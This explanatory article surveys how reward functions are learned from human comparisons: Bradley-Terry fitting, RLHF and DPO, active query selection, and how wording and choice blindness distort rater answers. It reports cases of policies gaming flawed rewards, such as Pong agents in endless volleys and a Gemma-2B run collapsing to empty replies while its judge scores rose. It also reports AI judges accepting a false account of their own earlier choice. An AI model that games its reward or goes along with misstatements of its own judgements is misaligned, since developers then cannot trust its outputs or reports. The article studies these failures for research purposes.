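# Learning Human Preferences from Comparisons: Known Failure Modes and Their Bearing on Safety

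## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Learning from comparisons is a way to train a robot or an AI model when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person looks at two options, such as two clips of a robot arm moving or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm estimates a reward function, which gives every option a number, higher for the options the person would tend to pick. The system then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions or writes responses, to get a high reward. When this last step uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

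The true reward function scores options as the person would on full reflection, and nobody observes it directly. The learned reward function is the algorithm's estimate of it, fitted to the person's answers. Developers train the policy to get a high learned reward, hoping that it will also get a high true reward.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea of learning a reward function from comparisons to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. Early machine-learning versions handled only small problems, usually with hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) replaced those features with deep neural networks, and later work on language models adopted its basic design.

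### Why comparisons

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a robot scrambling an egg to explain why they wanted to learn the reward function rather than write it by hand. To write it, somebody would have to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could score well on a rough formula while ruining the egg.

Demonstrations don't require a formula, but they do require a person who can do the task through the machine. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists the usual obstacles: awkward remote controls, arms with many joints, and the operator's cognitive limits. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, in which case even a perfect copy of their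 driving would be the wrong target.

People could also be asked for numerical scores, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robot tasks, a reward network trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on the exact total reward of each clip, probably because those totals vary so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

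An answer to a two-way question gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and clear of an obstacle. Each participant trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons, amounts that had given similar accuracy in simulation. Participants judged the arm trained with comparisons significantly better at the task. The arm trained with demonstrations alone sometimes did not reach for the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But participants did not rate the comparison system as easier to use, and several complained about the roughly 45 seconds the computer needed to produce each question. The study therefore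 does not clearly support the common claim that choosing is easier than demonstrating.

### The loop, step by step

In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the current policy acts for a while, producing trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The algorithm cuts segments of one to two seconds out of these trajectories and chooses a pair to show a person, called a query. To choose queries, it trains several reward networks on different samples of the answers so far and picks the pairs on which the networks disagree most, a simple form of active query selection.

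The rater watches both clips and chooses one, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the algorithm drops the pair. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. The algorithm refits the reward networks to all the answers it has, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward estimate. The improved policy behaves differently, which yields new clips to compare. These steps run in parallel, so the policy trains while the rater is still answering.

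In a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers per task performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward function. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 answers, were uneven. The policies did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in one game and much worse in others. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, in less than an hour, although nobody had a reward formula for a backflip. However, the researchers themselves answered the backflip questions, and each curve for human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run.

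### The Bradley-Terry model

An answer says nothing about rewards until the algorithm has a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward turns into answers. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options; for a trajectory segment, r is the sum of the rewards at each step. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is very large they almost never pick the worse option. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

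If a rater prefers A to B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of 9) are about 2.2. The log-odds equal β times the reward difference, so at β = 1 the reward of A exceeds that of B by 2.2. At β = 2, the same answers would imply a difference of only 1.1. Comparisons alone determine only the product of β and the reward difference. Many papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

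Comparisons also do not fix a zero point for the reward. Rewards of 2.2 and 0 predict a 90% preference, and so do rewards of 102.2 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula. No number of comparisons could distinguish these cases. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that for language models one can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any predicted answer. This is harmless for ranking responses to the same prompt, but it means that a forced choice between two bad responses does not record that both are bad.

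Fitting the reward is then a matter of maximum likelihood: the algorithm looks for the reward function under which the recorded answers were most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(β [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where the sum runs over all answered queries and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the current estimate gives A a 90% chance and the rater picks A, that answer adds 0.105 to the loss. If the rater picks B, it adds 2.303. With 100 answers of which 90 favour A, the total is lowest when the gap is 2.2, as one would hope. If all 100 favour A, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. This is one reason to penalise large weights in the reward network, as Christiano and colleagues did.

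A robot that has asked only a dozen questions has little business trusting a single best estimate. Bıyık and colleagues therefore keep a whole probability distribution over possible rewards. They assume that the reward of a trajectory is linear, R = w · Φ, where Φ lists measurable features such as the gripper's average distance from the goal and its height above the table, and w holds the weights this user puts on them. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the distribution b:

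b_new(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × b_old(w)

In a simple case, the user is equally likely at the start to be one of two types: a cautious user, who cares mostly about avoiding the obstacle, or a hurried one, who cares mostly about speed. Trajectory A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's for the cautious user and 2.2 lower for the hurried one. A single answer in favour of A raises the probability that the user is cautious from 50% to 90%, and a second, equally informative answer raises it to 98.8%. The calculation treats the two answers as independent given w, so it would also give 98.8% if a hurried user had misread both displays in the same way.

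### One user, or many thousands of labels

In robotics, the rater is usually also the person the robot will serve. Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant for 15 or 30 answers per task, and the robot had to learn only a few weights.

The procedure for language models differs on nearly every point. Developers start from a base policy, a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and then from examples of good responses. They draw pairs of responses to many prompts and collect labels from paid raters, who will probably never meet the eventual users. The reward model is typically also a language model, with an extra layer that outputs one number. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of Nvidia models, was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. These included 10,000 human-annotated examples and another 40,000 pairs with scores from −3 to 3 for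 how much better one response was. The developers added synthetic pairs by having a weaker model write the good response and inducing a stronger model to write the bad one.

Training then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for leaving the base policy:

expected learned reward − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The term KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the new policy π have moved from those of the base policy π₀, and λ is the optimisation strength. (Much of the literature writes β for the penalty weight 1/λ. It has nothing to do with the rater's β.) As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the responses. The problem has an exact solution:

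π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y))

for a response y to a prompt x. Return to the gap of 2.2, and suppose the base policy writes A and B equally often. At λ = 1 the trained policy writes A nine times as often as B, which happens to match the rater's own 90%. At λ = 3 the ratio is 729 to 1. A preference that one answer in ten contradicted has become a near-certainty, and any error in the estimated gap grows along with it.

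Best-of-N selection applies the same pressure without retraining. The system draws N responses from the base policy, scores each with the learned reward and returns the highest-scoring one. N = 1 is equivalent to sampling from the base policy. With N = 9, the returned response is on average at the 90th percentile of the base policy's responses, ranked by learned reward.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy:

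r(x, y) = (1/λ) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining loss contains only the policy, the base policy and the labelled pairs. DPO minimises this loss directly, without reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the older pipeline on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is built into the loss, and a mistaken label now affects the policy directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what raters' judgements are for, therefore applies almost all of its argument to DPO as well.

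### How much human comparison remains in 2026

Academic papers such as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) still describe RLHF as the dominant technique for shaping language models beyond their initial training. The second paper adds that the labels may come from humans or from language models. Developers' training reports suggest that RLHF now shares this role with other methods. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of training. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. For a rubric reward, an AI judge marks a response against explicit criteria and combines the marks into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

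Some models are now trained without a learned reward at this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data allows an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers did not need to train a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

Human comparisons are still used where no program can check the answer, though often indirectly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. Its training data include human preference sets and synthetic safety examples. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, this model compares every pair of responses that the policy produces for a prompt. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, which would be impractical for people to compare. *Rufus-Air*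 (2026) describes an even less direct use of human comparisons, with an existing open reward model and no newly collected labels. Training used the prompts from a public preference dataset but ignored the choices that raters had recorded in it.

The companies with the strongest models publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that paid workers still help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may enter training, but it does not distinguish human preferences from AI-generated ones. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can tune models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses.

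Human comparison is clearly still in use, though its share in the leading models is unknown. The indirect arrangements probably make each label matter more, because a reward model that has learned a rater's bias will apply it to every pair it scores.

### Where failure can enter

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. They also distinguish tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They count careless mistakes by hurried raters as tractable and people's inability to judge very difficult work as fundamental. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, but it helps in deciding what to do next, since for a fundamental problem they recommend either avoiding RLHF or adding other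 safeguards.

The 2017 experiments contain examples from each step. A rater's answer can be wrong or uninformative. In the Atari game Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level with human raters, although it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning when a program answered the queries using the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

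The fitted reward can be wrong even when every comparison is answered correctly. In one set of runs, a program again gave the answers, and the system made all its queries at the beginning of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the learned reward sometimes penalized losing points but did not reward scoring them.

How the reward is used also matters. The partly correct Pong reward may have been adequate for summarising clips of a beginner's play. The problem appeared when a policy was trained to maximise it. The policy became good at returning the ball and settled into extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

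## How the choice of queries can mislead the learner

Active query selection aims to learn as much as possible from the few answers a person is willing to give. Before each question, the learner scores many candidate queries by how informative their answers are likely to be, then shows the person the highest-scoring one. The disagreement between reward networks in the 2017 system was a rough score of this kind, and roboticists have since used more exact ones. Volume removal, one of the most popular, gives its highest possible score to a query whose answer provides no information.

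### Volume removal

Volume removal builds on the Bayesian update of b(w), the learner's distribution over the user's weights. After an answer a to a query Q, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate w by P(a | Q, w), the chance that a person with those weights would answer that way. The results add up to p̄(a), the average of P(a | Q, w) over the current distribution, and the learner then rescales them to add up to 1. The volume removed is 1 − p̄(a), the drop in total probability before rescaling. If people never made mistakes, it would be the total probability of the candidates that the answer rules out.

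The learner expects answer a with probability p̄(a), so the expected volume removed is

V(Q) = Σ p̄(a) × [1 − p̄(a)] = 1 − Σ p̄(a)²

where the sums run over the possible answers. With two options this equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), which peaks at 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely. That sounds sensible, since there is little point in asking a question whose answer is predictable.

However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query showing the same trajectory twice also maximizes V(Q), which cannot exceed 0.5 for a two-way query. The reward difference between identical trajectories is zero whatever w is, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 under every w. The average is then also 0.5, and so V(Q) = 0.5. By the same argument, a query showing K copies of one trajectory reaches the upper limit of 1 − 1/K.

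The trouble is that V(Q) depends only on the average p̄. An average of 50% can mean that different kinds of people would answer differently, which is what the learner hopes for, or that everybody would be tossing a coin. Take the cautious and the hurried user from the previous section, equally likely at the start, and three possible queries:

| Query | Cautious user picks A | Hurried user picks A | Volume removal | Information gain |
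|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users guess | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Both users are certain | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Both users are 90% reliable | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal cannot tell these queries apart, although the first reveals nothing about the user and the second settles the matter.

Earlier researchers had nevertheless used volume removal with some success. Bıyık and colleagues think it worked because the search for the best query is imperfect. It usually stops at a local peak of V(Q), where the queries are often more informative than a pair of identical clips.

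### Information gain

The last column of the table uses the alternative that they proposed. Information gain is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about w, measured by the entropy H:

I(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

For an answer with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit for a coin toss, 0.47 bits for a 90% probability and 0 for a certainty. An equivalent way to write information gain shows why it avoids the trap:

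I(Q) = H(a | Q) − E[H(a | Q, w)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate values of w. A good query is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the learner cannot predict. In the table, the first term is 1 bit for all three queries, and the second term is 1, 0 and 0.47 bits, so identical trajectories now get the lowest possible score.

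*Asking Easy Questions* illustrates the difference with a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The user might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. The question "4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?" is optimal under volume removal because it splits the range in half, but hardly anybody could tell the two speeds apart.

Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's favourite speed, and β = 1. A user whose favourite is 8 would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, and the answer would provide about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 versus 8 metres per second also splits the range in half and scores the same on volume removal, but its answer would provide about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

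Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so the learner picks one query at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for a finite set of candidate queries, this method is guaranteed to gather at least 95% as much information as the best sequence if it can ask about three times as many queries.

### Tests with simulated and real users

The 2019 experiments compared the two scores, information gain and volume removal, on four tasks: an abstract control problem, a simulated car, a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. In simulation, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal on every task. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early questions. But they gave only slightly fewer wrong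 answers than with randomly chosen queries, so much of the improvement over volume removal came from avoiding the bad questions that volume removal tends to select.

Fifteen people then answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 about a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. On all three tasks, they rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier (p < 0.005). They said more often with volume removal that they could not tell the two options apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. For those two tasks, participants also watched the behaviour each method had learned, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). The samples were small, and the researchers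 had first asked everyone to rank the relevant features, which probably made the answers more consistent.

A simpler remedy for hard questions is to let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" answer, governed by a number δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. At δ = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person comparing two identical clips says "about equal" 46% of the time. When A's reward is 2.2 higher, raising δ from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of wrongly choosing B from 10% to 4%, and 19% of answers become "about equal".

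In the simulations this option reduced errors and sped up learning with both scores. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, from which the learner can infer that two rewards are close. When the researchers discarded those answers, learning slowed on three of the four tasks. The option also stopped identical clips from being the best query for volume removal, but only because of the δ chosen. At δ = 0.69 the three answers to a pair of identical clips are equally likely, so this useless query is optimal again.

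### The cost of asking

A learner that always picks the best available query still needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q), in the same units as its information I(Q), and have the learner pick the query with the highest I(Q) − c(Q). They prove that the learner should stop exactly when this highest value is negative.

The first half of the proof is that if some query is worth at least its cost, asking it does no harm on average. For the second half, suppose that no single query is currently worth its cost. A series of queries could then be worthwhile only if earlier answers made later ones more valuable, but when answers are independent given w, earlier answers can only reduce what a later one is expected to add. The series is therefore worth no more than the total of its queries' individual values, which is less than their total cost. In simulations,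 once the researchers had tuned the cost on a separate group of simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best moment.

The rule requires somebody to decide how many bits of information a minute of the user's time is worth. It also relies on the learner's estimate of how much it has left to learn, so a learner that is confidently wrong will stop asking questions too early.

Computing the best query after every answer can also keep the person waiting, and nobody else can answer in the meantime. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore select several queries at once. Taking the highest-scoring queries does not work well, because they tend to be near-copies of each other and the second answer then adds little to the first. The method instead balances how informative the queries are against how varied they are.

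### The human model inside the score

Information gain favours easy questions only if the learner can identify which questions are easy. It relies entirely on the human model for this, because that model supplies every P(a | Q, w) in the formula.

The speed example shows how much the choice of β matters. Suppose the learner sets β to 100 instead of 1, and so assumes that people hardly ever err. The person's expected uncertainty almost vanishes, even for very close pairs. The formula then gives both "4.9 or 5.1?" and "2 or 8?" just under 1 bit, and so loses its advantage over volume removal. Worse, the learner would treat the answer to the first question as almost conclusive. A user who wants 8 metres per second has a 45% chance of saying 4.9, after which the learner would all but rule out every speed above 5.1 and choose its next questions on that basis.

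Even with a correct β, the Bradley-Terry model can give the wrong difficulty for a comparison, because it bases difficulty only on the difference in reward. It treats two clips that differ in one obvious respect and two that differ in five, some better and some worse, as equally easy to compare if the difference in total reward is the same. Bıyık and colleagues experimented with a cost function that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. They also show how to estimate β and δ along with w, and name the accuracy of the human model as the main limitation of their approach. When that model is wrong, the choice of pairs can also change which reward the learner infers.

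The early experiments used reward functions with only a handful of weights. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, extended information gain to more flexible functions. Neural networks have thousands of weights or more, which makes it hard to represent the distribution over rewards at all. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track this distribution within a space of 200 dimensions. They compared their method with four others on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each. Of the three scores they used to select queries, only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five methods. Disagreement between models, which the 2017 system used, did worse than random choice for at least one method.

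A program that followed the Bradley-Terry model generated the labels in those main experiments, so the learner's model of the human was correct by construction. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted the workers' answers well. They attribute this to differences between the workers, which a method built for a single person's preferences cannot represent.

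### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Information gain also depends on the learner's initial beliefs. Robots often begin with a few demonstrations, and people who demonstrate a task cannot attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a coffee mug might keep the mug upright and clear of the laptop but overlook how close it comes to a bystander. A standard learner may infer that the user doesn't mind the mug passing close to people, and then has to use its first queries to correct this mistake.

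*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) proposes correcting the starting distribution to prevent this. The method uses an earlier technique to sort a task's features into three groups: those the person demonstrated well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. A language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects queries about them.

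In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Merker and colleagues tried 20 combinations of task and neglected features, and scored the learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. The corrected start beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. However, when the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

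In the second part of the method, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on it. The learner then interprets the answer as a judgement of that feature alone. Twelve people tried the standard and corrected starts, each with and without explanations, and answered ten queries for each of two tasks per combination. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than expected from their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding personally how to weigh them.

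The study tested the method under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants the robot's objectives, showed them good examples and supplied the correct sorting of features, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could work out for itself what a real teacher had missed.

Directing attention also had a drawback in the simulations. Adding explanations to the standard learner eventually gave worse results than leaving them out, and with a single neglected feature, the full method's performance peaked early and then declined. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers show which distance they prefer but not how much spilled coffee they would accept to get it. The learner becomes more certain about that one feature without learning how to weigh it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the neglected features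 become clear, but have not yet tested this.

### Active and random selection for language models

Results from 2026 conflict on how much active selection helps with language models. One might expect it to be especially useful there, because developers can choose from far more pairs than any robot could show.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested active query selection in an online form of direct preference optimisation. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, an AI judge labels selected pairs, and training continues on the new labels. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain what to write. For those prompts, it then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is the reward implied by how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

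Active selection brought no consistent gain over random pairs across four models of up to 7 billion parameters. With GPT-5 as the judge, for instance, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, while the model trained on actively selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time. Each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as without it (9 seconds).

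The exception was runs that went badly wrong. In one run, Gemma-2B gave shorter and shorter responses until they were all empty, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with random pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed in this way. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. This protection was not reliable, though. On a different set of prompts, another model lost 9 points on average with active selection and gained 1 with random pairs. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapse can dominate it.

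*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a different set-up. Thirty language models answer every prompt, and a reward model estimates the quality of each response and how uncertain that estimate is. The two best selection rules pair a response that is probably good with one that is probably much worse. After fine-tuning on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 50.6 to about 63 out of 100, compared with 55 for random pairs. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of the selected pairs gave better results than training on 60,000 random ones. Yet three established active methods did worse than random selection. One selects the pairs the reward model is least certain about. The other two select for the best responses, so they often compare two strong answers that differ too little for the model to learn much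 from them.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, concentrating labels on close pairs. Its rule scores each pair by the width of the confidence interval around the estimated reward gap, minus the size of that gap. Pairs whose better response is already clear drop out, and the remaining labels go to the undecided ones. In a stylised case with 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, a method that selects pairs only by uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels to identify the better response in every pair. The new rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On a public dataset of human choices, training on pairs selected by the rule also predicted unseen answers more accurately than training on randomly selected pairs.

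| Study | Source of the pairs | Pairs selected | Labels | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Uncertain prompts, large gaps in implicit reward | AI judges | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Large gaps in predicted quality | AI judge | Better fine-tuned models from far fewer pairs |
| Zhao and Jun | An existing dataset | Pairs whose better response is undecided | Recorded human choices | Better prediction of unseen choices |

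Both methods favor large gaps, so that preference alone cannot explain why the first two studies disagree. The source of the pairs is a more likely reason. Thirty models of very different strength produce plenty of good and bad responses to choose between, while responses from a single model tend to be similar. Oh and colleagues suspect that a model's own responses are already so relevant to its training that a random sample is good enough.

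How the gap is estimated probably matters too. At the start of online training, the policy and the base policy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and ranking by gap is arbitrary. Melikidze and colleagues instead estimate the gap with a separate reward model, which they retrain as labels arrive.

The contrast with Zhao and Jun has more to do with the goal. They want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so the close pairs are the ones left to learn, provided the assumed human model is correct and there are enough labels to average out mistakes. Fine-tuning seems to benefit more from clear contrasts. One method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and labels the large model's as better without asking a judge. This method produced the best fine-tuned model but the worst reward model.

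Whether active selection is worthwhile also depends on who labels the pairs. Spending three minutes of computation per cycle on selection makes little sense when an AI judge could label more random pairs in that time, but it adds little if each label takes a doctor half an hour. None of the three studies collected new answers from people, so they don't show whether well-chosen pairs of long responses would also be easier for human raters to judge, as was the case with robot clips in 2019.

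## How wording, order and setting change the answers

The methods for choosing queries all assume that people already have a preference and consult it when asked. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. They have found that people often work out a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and sometimes answer without having one. In either case, changing the wording, order or setting can change the answer, and the algorithm cannot detect this from a single answer.

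### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people build a ranking of their options when asked, rather than reporting a complete one they already have. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although both describe the same outcome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this older research to RLHF in *Position*.

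In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to a survey question barely predicted their answers to the same question months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The standard question in RLHF, "which response is better?", is only one way to frame a comparison. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites an experiment in which one of two holiday destinations had both more good features and more bad features than the other. People tended to pick that destination both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The paper suggests that asking raters only for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to what makes a response harmful. Other researchers have reworded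 the question to make people judge by a chosen criterion (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025).

These effects are a problem for the idea of a true reward, which scores options as the person would on full reflection. If two wordings lead the same person to different answers after equally careful thought, there is no single true reward for the algorithm to recover.

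### Four things an answer can reflect

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four cases, and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale:

| What lies behind the answer | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions | Ask the same question again in a later session |
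| An attitude made on the spot | One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54 | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
| An artefact of the instrument | One person scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 and then 1, probably without reading it the first time | Swap the order, change the form, or check how people understood the task |
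| A stable preference | The person gives much the same score each time | Answers survive all these tests, fit related answers and predict what the person does |

The tests overlap more than the table suggests. Someone who makes up an attitude on the spot may also change their answer when the same question is repeated. But someone who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developers intended. Researchers need interviews, or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the same term, to detect this.

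The PRISM examples come from 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to having no attitude, 14 to an attitude formed on the spot, 4 to an artefact and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These figures are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores and sorted them largely by judging whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. As a result, all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were placed in the no-attitude group.

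### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, participants saw the chosen response alone on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to justify their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

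Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The original experiment, which used photographs of faces, found a similar rate of 87%.

It would be easy to conclude that the participants had no real preferences, but the experiment did not test that. The swap came after the choice. A person can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs for good reasons and then forget which paragraph contained what. The written justifications suggest that this happened quite often:

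| Content of the justification | Trials |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong response | 18 |
| Described the response originally chosen, though the other was on screen | 69 |
| Described the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 |

In about a third of the trials, then, participants kept their original reasons but did not report the swap. Some people probably noticed it and kept quiet. Nine participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had never objected to it during the task. Language models initially sorted the justifications, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

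The 42 trials in the third row are the most troubling. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Developers who ask raters to explain their choices as a quality check could easily have accepted this justification, even though a fluent justification is weak evidence that the person holds the preference it defends.

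The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because real annotation platforms don't swap people's choices. Wu also measured how well reward models withstand corrupted labels. Asking the same people the same questions again would test the stability of their answers more directly, but Wu left that to future work.

### AI judges as replacements

Wu tested whether AI judges would be steadier by putting 15 language models through a similar procedure. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and gave its reasons. Wu then replied as though the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the switch at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

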